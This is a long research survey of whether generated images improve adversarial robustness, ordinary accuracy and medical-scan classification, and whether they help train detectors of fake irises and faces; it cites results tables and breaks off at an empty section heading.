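Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that even in a simple statistical model, learning to be robust can take far more examples than learning to be accurate, whatever the training algorithm. The same is true of a small invented example with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise.

Each input consists of 10,000 numbers. Every number averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with added noise of standard deviation 5. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and predicts the class from the sign of the total. It learns each weight by averaging the corresponding number over the training examples, after flipping the signs of examples from the −1 class. With a single training example, the weights are mostly noise. But their errors largely cancel over 10,000 numbers, so the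 total for a new input from the +1 class averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, and its sign is almost never wrong.

If an attacker can shift every number by up to 0.5, the best attack pushes each number against the sign of its weight. This lowers the total by half the sum of the weights' absolute values. Errors in the weights no longer cancel in this sum, because each error helps the attacker whether it is positive or negative.

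| Training examples | Average total before the attack | Amount the attacker can remove | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | about 0% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10,800 | 29% |
| 9 | 10,000 | 7,800 | 99% |
| 25 | 10,000 | 5,800 | nearly 100% |

A classifier needs only one training example for ordinary accuracy but about nine for robustness. If the noise is as large as a classifier trained on one example can tolerate, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, and images have thousands of features.

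The extra examples do not all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the expected robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, and only the accuracy part needs labels. On CIFAR-10, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) got more than 95% of the benefit of additional labelled images from the same number of unlabelled ones. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reached 59.53% on the leaderboard, compared with 44.04% for the best-known early method.

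Much of this work took its additional photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection its creators later withdrew because it contained offensive pictures. Researchers then had to look for another source of unlabelled images, and a generator can supply as many as they like.

### Growing the training set from its own images

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained a diffusion model on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They labelled its output with an ordinary classifier trained on the same images. With 100 million generated images, robust accuracy reached 66.10%. The best earlier result without additional data was 57.14%, and the same method had reached 65.87% with additional real photographs.

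The pipeline used no outside data, so the generated images held no information beyond the 50,000 originals. They still improved robustness about as much as a large supply of new photographs, so the gain must have come from better use of the same information.

Gowal and colleagues tested a very simple generator. They fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the 5,000 training images of each class and drew a million samples, which look like coloured fog. Adding these samples still raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points when real images made up 80% of each training batch, but lowered it when real images made up less than half. They also argue theoretically that such crude data are enough for a network of unlimited capacity if the classifier that labels the data is right on realistic images, and if the generator has some chance of producing any realistic image but practically never produces an image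 that is adversarial to that classifier. For a network of limited capacity, the generated distribution should match the real one, so the quality of the generated images matters more.

Wang and colleagues kept almost the same training procedure but used a newer diffusion model. They also ran the most informative controlled comparison. Every row below uses the same network, 400 epochs and the same number of images per epoch, so additional images make the training data more varied without lengthening training.

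| Generated images available | Robust accuracy at the best epoch | Robust accuracy at the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Across five runs with a million images, the standard deviation was 0.12 points, so a gain of ten points is far too large to be due to chance. Most of the gain came from the first 500,000 images. With that many images, robust overfitting had disappeared because the network could no longer memorise the training set.

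More generated images helped when training also ran longer. With 20 million generated images and a larger batch size, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the robust accuracy of even the best checkpoint from 54.57% to 53.13%. Generated images are therefore useful partly because they make longer training worthwhile.

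These runs also fit the distinction between the number of generated examples and their weight. Each batch was 30% real with up to a million generated images and 20% real with more, so a fiftyfold increase in the number of generated images barely changed their weight. With a million generated images, batches that were 30% real did better than all-real or all-generated ones, as the U-shaped error curve would suggest.

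### The present state on CIFAR-10

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also use the diffusion model as a teacher. They feed it a slightly noisy copy of each training picture and record its internal activations. An additional loss term trains the classifier to produce similar internal features from the attacked version of that picture. The diffusion model is not used after training.

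The table shows their best result and the earlier steps, all tested with AutoAttack at 8/255. A WideResNet is a convolutional network whose name gives its depth and width, and ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer.

| Generated images | Network | Epochs | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | WideResNet-34-10 | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
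| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 50 million, with the diffusion model as teacher | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 95.13% | 72.03% |

Architecture and training length also differ between the rows, so the generated images alone do not explain the rise of almost 17 points. In the controlled comparison, which fixed the training length, they added about ten points. The larger network accounts for much of the step from 67.31% to 70.69%, since the smaller one had reached 67.17% with 50 million images. The teacher adds little in the last row, since the same transformer reached 71.31% without it. It helps most, by 2.4 points, when there are no generated images. This pattern is consistent with both methods drawing partly on the same knowledge in the diffusion model.

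The leaderboard record is higher, at 73.71%, set by a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million generated images. The top ten entries were all trained with generated images or build on a network that was. The best entry trained with additional real photographs instead reached 66.56%. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, but the 72.03% of Huang and colleagues would not have taken first place.

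### How far more images could take it

Bartoldson and colleagues set out to learn whether scale alone could finish the job. They trained eight network sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million images from generators of seven quality levels. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two are closer. To the results they fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

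loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images, and the first two parts shrink as these grow. E is the floor that remains. Both B and E depend on the FID, and worse images raise the floor. With good images, extra computing power is best used to enlarge the network and the training set at about the same rate. With the worst generator, most of it should go into the network, because more bad images help little.

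The formula implied that earlier record networks were too large for the number of images they were trained on. With the same amount of computation as the 70.69% network, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59%. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%. This is one of the rare cases where a classifier needs almost no real examples, though the generator still needed them.

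As training scales further, the fitted curve levels off near 90%, even with an unlimited supply of perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs from 2024. The exact plateau is very uncertain because this extrapolates to around a billion times the computation of the largest run. The slow rate of improvement is better supported because it already appears within the tested range.

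To find out whether the remaining errors are avoidable, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified. They recognised about 64% on average. Assuming people would also recognise every image that the network got right, human accuracy on the whole test set is 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or had turned it into something else, such as a horse into another animal. Without these images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49%.

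The panel had only three colleagues, and the attacks targeted the network, so the study does not measure how people would fare against attacks designed to fool humans. The finding about invalid images is more solid. On pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, a limit of 8/255 apparently lets an attacker change what the picture shows, which makes 100% accuracy under attack the wrong target.

### Larger pictures and a different attack

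ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, is a harder test. Huang and colleagues started from networks pretrained on a large collection of other images. They trained them adversarially at a tighter limit of 4/255, with and without four million generated pictures. They also tested the networks against a kind of attack not used in the training, one that limits the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of all squared changes) to 2.0.

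| Network | Generated images | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at ℓ2 = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | none | 49.40% | 40.01% |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 4 million | 54.34% | 43.54% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | none | 51.62% | 53.26% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 4 million | 54.88% | 50.75% |

Generated images helped both networks against the attack used in training, by 4.9 and 3.3 points. Against the ℓ2 attack, the convolutional network gained 3.5 points but the transformer lost 2.5. That loss is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is more than twice the standard deviation with generated images (1.03 points), although the standard deviation comes from only three runs.

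The two limits allow different attacks. A perturbation of 4/255 in every colour value of a 224 by 224 picture has an ℓ2 norm of about 6, three times the ℓ2 limit here. But under the ℓ2 limit an attacker can concentrate the change on a small patch and alter its colour values by far more than 4/255. Training against faint changes across the whole picture does not necessarily prepare a network for strong changes in one place, and more training images of the same kind may fit the network more closely to the attack used in training.

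That explanation is a guess, and the CIFAR-10 results give it mixed support. Robust accuracy against an ℓ2 attack rose from 62.28% without generated images to 70.25% in the 20-million row of the earlier table. It then fell to 69.78% in the 50-million row, while accuracy at 8/255 rose by more than three points. With the diffusion model as teacher, the ImageNet transformer's ℓ2 accuracy recovered to 55.81%, so generated images do not inevitably cause the loss.

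### Why generated images help

The best-documented part of the explanation for why generated data improves robustness is that robust overfitting disappears. Adversarial training has unusually high variance, and a diffusion model's bias is small by comparison, so generated images reduce error from variance by more than they add error from bias, even when they make up most of each batch.

Huang and colleagues looked for signs of this inside the networks. They counted how many independent directions in the features computed just before a network's final decision are needed to keep 99% of its ordinary accuracy. The count was 14 after adversarial training on real images and 11 when generated images were added. This lower rank means that the network relies on fewer patterns, presumably ones that generalise better. The difference is small and comes from one architecture on CIFAR-10. Using the diffusion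 model as a teacher raised the count from 14 to 42 without generated images but also improved robustness, so low rank is hardly a requirement for robustness.

They connect the lower rank with an earlier observation that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. Wang and colleagues had suggested nearly the reverse, that some generated images are difficult to classify robustly and that these account for the benefit. Their evidence is that accuracy on the training set falls as the number of generated images grows. But accuracy would fall anyway once the set is too large to memorise, so the fall is weak evidence of how difficult the individual images are.

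Results in ordinary training may have been disappointing because the generated images were too easy, lying well inside their class. Adversarial training may avoid this problem because the attack moves every image towards the boundary between classes before the network trains on it. None of these studies tested this directly.

Earlier papers mostly credited better image quality. Huang and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, and several of Wang and colleagues' own measurements support the doubt. All of these used a million generated images:

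| Kind of generator | Steps per image | FID (lower is closer to real) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told which class to draw | 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% |
| Told which class to draw | 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% |
| Told which class to draw | 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% |
| Not told, labels added afterwards | 20 | 1.96 | 62.45% |

Images generated with the fewest steps score poorly on this measure, yet adding them to training raises robust accuracy above the 54.37% reached with real images alone. Ten steps give most of the possible gain, and going to 20 adds half a point. The last row has a better FID than the second but lower robust accuracy. A likely reason is that its labels came from a classifier that mislabels about 4% of real test images.

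Image quality still matters more than the table suggests when the training set is very large. In the scaling experiments of Bartoldson and colleagues, networks trained on lower-quality images stopped improving sooner, and the floor E was higher. A developer with a mediocre generator can therefore expect a substantial gain from the first million images but not much more from the next hundred million.

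### Guarantees instead of tests

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack only records that four attacks failed. Certified robustness is a proof that no perturbation within a stated size can change the answer for a given picture. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, obtain such proofs from networks with a known Lipschitz constant K, which means that the output can change by at most K times the change in the input, both measured by the ℓ2 norm. If the score of the correct class exceeds the runner-up's by a margin m, the answer is safe within a radius of

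m / (√2 × K)

With K = 1 and a margin of 0.4, the radius is 0.283, or about 72/255. Calculating it takes a single pass through the network, and the result holds against any future attack.

Generated images also raise guaranteed accuracy. At a radius of 72/255, the certified accuracy of Lai and colleagues' network on CIFAR-10 rose from 57.2% to 67.4% with four million generated images. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs in 100 classes, one million generated images raised it from 29.1% to 37.7%. On ImageNet, two million raised it only from 27.9% to 30.3%, but this was fewer than two generated images per real one. For comparison, their new architecture and loss function together improved on the previous best design by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 when both designs used generated images.

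These results show that generated images do more than teach a network to resist the particular attacks in AutoAttack. However, they depend on a small Lipschitz constant, which makes a network less flexible. Even when trained with generated images, the CIFAR-10 network labels only 87.2% of unperturbed pictures correctly. A radius of 72/255 in the ℓ2 norm is also a small change when spread over a whole picture.

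### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks generally make more mistakes than ordinary ones on unperturbed images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models were on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model and 7.6 points less accurate than an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture. On ImageNet, the gaps were 17.9 and 8.5 points. The ten most robust models were closer to the best ordinary model, trailing it by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.1 on ImageNet.

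The comparison with the best ordinary model overstates the downside of robustness, because it also reflects differences in architecture and, in some cases, training data. Matching models by architecture is fairer, but Bunzel found exact matches for only 90 models and used a related architecture for another 94.

Adversarial training causes most of this loss of accuracy on unperturbed images, and generated images reduce it. In Wang and colleagues' controlled comparison, accuracy on unperturbed test images rose from 84.55% without generated images to 91.24% with 50 million. The undefended network on the leaderboard, which has the same architecture, scores 94.78%, so the loss fell from about ten points to three and a half. Longer training brought it close to two. More training data does not guarantee such an improvement. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that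 it can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models, and adds cases in which it lowers a robust model's accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

A two-point loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs can still be decisive for a developer. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a network that misclassifies 2% more of the ordinary inputs makes about 200 new mistakes for every attack.

### Beyond small changes to pixels

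All the figures above are for an attacker who starts from a genuine picture and changes it only within a small limit. Someone holding a printed eye in front of a border camera has no such limit. A photograph of the print differs from one of the live eye by far more than 8/255 at most pixels, as would two photographs of the same eye in different light. A cloned voice is an entirely new recording. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore gives no bound on how often masks, prints or cloned voices succeed. Huang and colleagues warn that results on standard benchmarks may create a false sense of security about attacks outside the test, and their own ℓ2 result shows that the benefit can fail to carry over even to another kind of small pixel change.

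Robustness to adversarial perturbations may conflict with detecting spoofing. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its answer when a picture changes slightly, and it makes networks less sensitive to fine detail. A detector of printed eyes has to distinguish a picture of a real eye from an almost identical picture of a printed one, and the printer's faint dot pattern may be the only evidence of the print.

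## Does generated data reduce ordinary mistakes on real images and medical scans?

Most classifiers are never attacked with computed perturbations, and their users mainly want to know how often they mislabel an ordinary photograph or scan. Generated images have lowered this error rate in some experiments and raised it in others. The reductions were often only one or two percentage points, far less than the ten or so points that generated images added to robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A fair test also has to compare generated images with easier ways of enlarging a training set, such as distorting the real images or finding more of them.

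### The ImageNet result of 2023 and what followed

When researchers mixed GAN images into the ImageNet training set, accuracy mostly fell. But in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) improved accuracy. They further trained Imagen, Google's text-to-image diffusion model, on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, then used it to generate 1.2 million new ones with the same class proportions. The table gives accuracy on real test photographs for five of their classifiers. The ResNets are convolutional networks, "RS" marks a version with a better training recipe, and the DeiTs are transformers.

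| Classifier | Real only | Generated only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.39% | 69.24% | 78.17% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.59% | 72.38% | 80.15% |
| ResNet-RS-152 | 82.81% | 74.46% | 83.10% |
| DeiT-B | 81.79% | 74.55% | 82.84% |
| DeiT-L | 82.22% | 74.60% | 83.05% |

Training on real and generated images together gave higher accuracy than training on real images alone in all twelve comparisons, but among the convolutional networks the gain shrank from 1.8 percentage points to 0.3 as the real-only baseline improved. ResNet-50 lost most of its gain with three generated images per real one, and with nine it was 2.7 points less accurate than with real images alone. Accuracy kept rising up to nine generated images per real one only when the images were 64 by 64 pixels.

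Newer image generators do not always make better training data. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, compared thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. They used each model to make 100,000 pictures of 200 ImageNet classes, trained a ResNet-50 on those pictures alone, and tested it on real photographs. When the prompt was just the class name, the newer generators tended to give worse classifiers, although they followed prompts better and made more attractive pictures.

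The main reason seems to be that the generated images lack variety. The team measured coverage, the share of real images with at least one generated image nearby in a network's feature space. Classifiers did better when coverage was higher, and many of the poor generators produced images that clustered tightly in a small region of that space. Long captions written from real photographs restored some of the variety but did little for fine texture.

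Many image generators work on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end, and these steps alone cause part of the texture problem. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used the components of three generators that perform these steps to compress and expand real photographs, then trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy on untouched photographs fell from 73.0% to about 70%. For a classifier given only the finest detail, it fell from 51.6% to about 37%.

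These experiments give reason to doubt that a newer generator will make better training data. They don't contradict the 2023 result, because they used unmodified generators and no real training images, while the 2023 study fine-tuned its generator on ImageNet and mixed the generated images with real ones.

### Generated images against retrieved ones

Imagen was trained on a large collection of captioned images before it was trained on ImageNet. Some of the 2023 gain may therefore have come from those outside images, and a developer with access to them could have trained a classifier on the relevant ones directly. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared training on generated images with training on relevant images from the generator's own training data. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator trained on LAION-2B, a public collection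 of two billion captioned images from the web.

This is the right baseline because a generator learns what things look like from its training images. Earlier studies often compared generated images of the target classes with a general collection of real images, where the generated set can give better results simply because it shows the right subjects.

Geng and colleagues built two sets of training images for each task. For the generated set, a language model wrote captions for each class and Stable Diffusion turned them into images. For the retrieved set, they searched LAION-2B for captions containing the class name, or for images and captions close to it in the shared space where the CLIP network places images and text. They removed retrieved images that matched the test data. From each set they kept the 30% of images closest to their class name in CLIP's space, and used these to fine-tune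 a CLIP image network.

Their main measure was linear probing, in which they froze the fine-tuned network and trained a new final layer on the task's real training images. The table shows the results for telling aircraft models apart, the task where generated images helped most.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7% |
| 250,000 generated | 70.7% |
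| 500,000 generated | about 72% |
| 15,000 retrieved | about 72% |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7% |

About 33 generated images had the same effect as one retrieved image. The CLIP network had already been trained on the retrieved images as part of LAION-2B, but training it again on these relevant images with class labels evidently improved it.

On ImageNet, fine-tuning on generated images lowered zero-shot accuracy (accuracy without a new final layer), and using more of them lowered it further. Accuracy with a newly trained final layer (linear probing) barely changed. Fine-tuning on retrieved images raised zero-shot accuracy. On all five tasks, which included ImageNet, cars, flowers and textures, retrieved images did at least as well as the same number of generated ones.

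Adding generated images to the full retrieved aircraft set made the classifier significantly worse than using the retrieved set alone, so the generated images did not complement the retrieved ones. Geng and colleagues also cite Burg and colleagues (2023), who added images to ImageNet. Retrieved images worked better than generated ones when only part of ImageNet was available, and the two worked equally well with the full set. The generator was again Stable Diffusion, so this does not settle how well retrieved images would have worked in the Imagen experiment, but it suggests that a generator was not necessary for the gain.

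### Separating bad texture from wrong content

Generated pictures could be less useful for training than real ones because the generator leaves traces, such as blurred edges, or because it draws the object incorrectly. A real Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but many of the generated ones had a different number of engines or the wrong wheels.

To separate the two, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved real images and had Stable Diffusion remove it. The resulting images keep the original scene but contain traces of the generator. The noise strength γ runs from 0 to 1, and at higher values the generator redraws more of the picture. They trained on these altered images at ten values of γ.

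Every amount of noise lowered accuracy on aircraft, but on ImageNet there was no significant loss until γ reached 0.5, presumably because a cat with a smudged eye is still easy to recognize. Generator traces therefore do harm, mostly where the classes differ in small details. But at γ = 0.5 the altered images, which were full of traces but still had the right engines, gave much better classifiers than images generated from scratch, so wrong content must account for much of the remaining harm. On aircraft, the altered images still gave better results at higher noise levels that damaged the engines and wheels. Geng and colleagues suspect that the layout of the original photographs still helped.

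Automatic filtering with CLIP did not catch generated images that showed the wrong thing. Three generated "flutes" scored between 0.263 and 0.285, although a person can see at once that they are not flutes. These scores were higher than 0.249, which was enough to place a retrieved flute in the top 30%.

Retrieval is possible only if the developer can search the generator's training data. If a company keeps that data secret or privacy law forbids sharing it, the generator may be the only way to access the information in the data. The study also covered only one family of generators and one kind of classifier.

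### Rare injuries and faulty welds

Web collections contain few pictures of the subjects for which developers most need more data. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* tested generators on one such subject, the injuries that a robot must recognise through its camera after a disaster. The researchers had 362 photographs of 211 actors and medical manikins made up to look injured. Four hours of preparation and photography typically produced 8 to 16 usable pictures, whereas a generator could make 2,000 per class in under 48 hours on a single GPU.

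The five tasks included detecting severe bleeding and head injuries. For each task, the team put 70% of the subjects in the training set and enlarged every class to 2,000 images. The baseline was AugMix, which randomly distorts real pictures and blends the results, and needs very little computation. Three of the generative methods made variations of real photographs. Three others trained on the real photographs and then made new pictures, while OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5 made new pictures from prompts alone.

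The team measured macro-recall, the share of each class that the classifier recognises, averaged over the classes. The averages below are calculated from their results for a ResNet-50.

| Method | Starts from a real photograph | Average change against AugMix, in points | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | yes | +6.7 | 3 of 5 |
| Img2Img with DreamBooth | yes | +4.2 | 4 of 5 |
| Img2Img | yes | +3.8 | 3 of 5 |
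| DreamBooth | no | −2.2 | 2 of 5 |
| StyleGAN2 | no | −2.2 | 3 of 5 |
| Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned | no | −4.7 | 1 of 5 |
| gpt-image-1.5 | no | −13.7 | 1 of 5 |

No method beat AugMix on all five tasks with either type of classifier. Individual results ranged from 26.9 points worse to 32.6 points better. Each validation set had only about 63 people, so swings of this size partly reflect a few individuals, and the ranking of similar methods means little. The advantage of methods that start from real photographs is more believable, because their images also stayed closer to the real ones in feature space. StyleGAN2 sometimes copied its training photographs. In one class, about 1.3% of its images were closer to a training photograph than any two training photographs were to each other.

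The researchers repeated the test on photographs of robot welds, where they had far more data. A classifier trained on 2,000 real images per class had a macro-recall of 77.5%. When they used only 500 real images per class and added generated ones to reach 2,000, macro-recall was between 75.4% and 77.8% across the five generative methods. Using AugMix, which makes distorted copies of real images, to add the other 1,500 gave 80.5%. Generated images could thus replace most of the real ones, but distorted copies worked better. The team gives no result for the 500 real images alone, so it is unclear whether the generated ones added anything.

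### Why easy examples teach little

The same researchers picked about 50 of the best pictures from each of five generative methods and used them to test classifiers trained on real photographs with AugMix. Depending on the method, recall was 11% to 45% higher on the generated pictures than on comparable real ones. The generated pictures typically showed textbook injuries in good light, with no dirt over the wound.

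A classifier learns so little from such pictures because of the usual loss function, −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct class. With this loss, each example pushes up the score of the correct class with a strength of 1 − p. That strength is 0.01 for a picture recognised with p = 0.99 and 0.5 for one on the decision boundary between two classes, where p = 0.5, so a thousand easy pictures together push only as hard as twenty borderline ones. The easy pictures also make the classifier more certain about clear cases, which doesn't help it with the half-hidden wound that it gets wrong.

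People had chosen the 50 pictures for being coherent and correctly labelled, which may have favoured easy ones. But Adamkiewicz and colleagues saw a similar pattern without hand-picking pictures. Classifiers trained on real photographs did well on generated pictures, but those trained on generated pictures did much worse on real photographs. This would happen if the generator reproduced typical members of each class but left out the untypical ones that the real class includes.

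Easy generated pictures can still help. When the trauma researchers added the hand-picked pictures to the real ones and applied AugMix to everything, macro-recall improved in 11 of 25 cases. Pictures made by Img2Img, which varies a real photograph, helped on four of the five tasks, but every method worsened results on leg injuries.

### Brain tumours, by classifier and ratio

Medical scans are easier to imitate than disaster scenes in one respect, because the patient's position and the lighting hardly vary. In *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?*, Noriega Cedeño (2026) used a public collection of brain scans divided into four classes, three for different kinds of tumour and one for no tumour. Noriega Cedeño trained twelve GANs, one for each combination of class and viewing direction, on a few hundred scans each, then added one or two generated scans per real one.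 The generated scans were either unfiltered or filtered by removing the least typical and choosing a varied subset of the rest.

The first of the three classifiers was a random forest (a large set of decision trees) that used fixed image features from a network trained on ordinary photographs. The second was a small convolutional network trained from scratch. The third was MobileViTV2, a pretrained network that combines convolutions with a transformer. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test scans, averaged over ten training runs.

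| Classifier | Real only | 1:1 | 1:2 | Filtered 1:1 | Filtered 1:2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 80.69% | 80.30% | 80.32% | 79.59% | 80.29% |
| Convolutional network | 93.92% | 94.92% | 94.99% | 94.70% | 94.67% |
| MobileViTV2 | 94.18% | 94.91% | 94.96% | 94.98% | 94.70% |

The random forest got slightly worse and both neural networks got slightly better, by about 11 scans in a thousand at most. The ratio and the filter made little difference. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Noriega Cedeño found significant gains only for MobileViTV2, in every setting except filtered 1:2, and concluded that it benefited most. That ranking is doubtful because the averages in the table imply that the convolutional network gained more than MobileViTV2 in three of the four settings. Those averages imply gains of 0.75 to 1.07 points for the convolutional network, but the gains reported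 with the significance tests are 0.57 to 0.72. Noriega Cedeño does not explain the discrepancy.

The design also favoured the generated scans. Each neural network run set aside a fifth of the real scans for validation, but the GANs were trained on the whole training set. The generated scans could therefore contain information from nearly 1,000 real scans that the baseline networks never trained on. The random forest had no validation set, so its baseline already used every real scan, and it was the one classifier that did not improve with generated scans. Its fixed features are another plausible explanation for this.

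Here too, realism was a poor guide to usefulness. On scans whose tumour type and viewing direction it had identified correctly, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 distinguished real from generated only 57.7% of the time. Yet even the best GAN covered less than 9% of the variety in its real scans.

The convolutional network performed best after 63 to 102 passes through the mixed data, compared with 177 through the real data alone. But each mixed pass contained two or three times as many images, so the network processed slightly more images in total. The study did not compare generated scans with distorted real ones. It also had no patient identifiers, so scans of the same person may appear in both the training and the test data.

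### New hospitals and underrepresented patients

The largest reported medical gains come from tests on patients unlike those in the training set. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained diffusion models on tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs. They kept the real proportions of each diagnosis but could generate equal numbers of, for example, men and women. They then tested classifiers on held-out data from the original sources and on data from other sources.

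The slide classifiers had to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, and hospitals differ in how they stain the tissue. At a hospital absent from training, the classifier trained on the best mixture of real and generated images was 48.5% more accurate, in relative terms, than one trained on unaltered real images. It was only 3.2% more accurate than one trained on real images with randomly shifted colours, so most of the gain was available without a generator. The best mixture also used the colour shifts.

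The chest X-rays give the clearest evidence, because the team trained both the generator and the classifier on 201,055 images from one American collection and tested the classifier on 17,723 images from another that neither had been trained on. Using generated images raised the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Averaged over five conditions, the AUC rose by 5.2% in relative terms on the new collection, more than on the original one. The difference in AUC between men and women shrank by 44.6%. The classifier with the best balance of accuracy and fairness was trained only on generated images, the reverse of the ImageNet result.

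For skin disease, the team limited the training set to at most 100 images from the less common sex. Adding generated images helped the classifier detect a larger share of dangerous conditions, such as melanoma. The share rose by 27.3% on patients from the original American population and by 63.5% on Australian patients. The Australian gain was larger partly because the generator had also learned from unlabelled images from the Australian source, and partly because the sex that was rare in training was the majority in the Australian test set.

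Dermatologists judged only half of the generated skin images good enough to diagnose. When they gave a diagnosis, their first choice matched the intended condition 56% of the time, about the same as the 54% for real images in a comparison with other dermatologists.

A classifier's fairness needs to be tested again at each new hospital. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, which does not involve generated data, found that classifiers adjusted to treat groups equally on data like their training data often lost that fairness in new settings. A strength of Ktena and colleagues' study is that they measured the gap between the sexes on outside data. But their second X-ray collection had no race labels, so they could show the 31.7% reduction in the gap between racial groups only for patients like those in training.

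### How scarce the data are, and for whom

Generated data should help more when real data are scarcer, and this seems to hold for photographs. In *Conditional Generation from Unconditional Diffusion Models using Denoiser Representations* (2023), generated images raised a network's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a much smaller version of ImageNet, from 53.98% to 63.15%. On full ImageNet, the best gain in Azizi and colleagues' experiments was under two percentage points. The comparison is rough because the generators differed.

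The trauma photographs were far scarcer, and there the gains were unreliable, probably because the generators had less to learn from. In Ktena and colleagues' slide experiments, few images were labelled, but the generator also learned from 1.8 million unlabelled ones. With few labels from two of the hospitals, it helped the classifier match methods that had 100 times as many. The trauma generators had about 250 photographs and whatever they had retained from web images, few of which show such wounds. A hospital with thousands of unlabelled scans and a few hundred diagnoses is therefore much better placed to benefit from generated data than one with only a few hundred scans.

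A task can be specialised because its classes differ only in fine details, as well as because its images look unusual. Aircraft photographs are common on the web, but telling one aircraft model from another takes details that Stable Diffusion got wrong. For such tasks, using a generator to vary real photographs slightly is safer than generating images from a class name, though on aircraft even slight variation gave worse results than leaving the photographs unchanged.

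## Does generated data help to catch fake irises, faces and fingerprints?

Developers have tried training detectors of fake eyes and fingers on generated data because examples of real attacks take a lot of work to collect. These detectors rely on small details, such as a printer's dots or the texture of a patterned contact lens. Image generators often get such details wrong, so generated data may be poorly suited to this training.

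### How a detector works and what a fake costs

The software first finds and crops the eye, face or fingertip in the picture, and a neural network then scores the crop. During training, the network learns whatever separates the bona fide pictures from the attacks. Useful signs include odd reflections, flat texture and moiré, the wavy pattern that appears in photographs of screens. Some face detectors search a video for the faint colour changes that the pulse causes in living skin, and some fingerprint readers measure the conductivity of the finger. The network can also learn irrelevant signs, for instance if the researchers photographed all their attacks in the same room.

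*Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work collecting attack pictures can take. The attacker wears a stretchy nylon mask, printed with a victim's face, that pulls over the head. The researchers bought 28 of these masks from an online seller and spent three months filming 25 people and three mannequins wearing them. This gave 51,218 attack pictures but only 28 printed faces. Early collections were much smaller. Two of those described in *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (2021) cover 50 people each.

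Pictures of fake faces are sometimes plentiful. The CelebA-Spoof collection has 625,537 pictures of 10,177 people (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2021, *CelebA-Spoof Challenge 2020 on Face Anti-Spoofing*). For faces, the shortage is more of variety than of number. Manasa and colleagues complain that many existing collections cover too few materials, cameras and recording conditions.

### Translating genuine eyes into fakes

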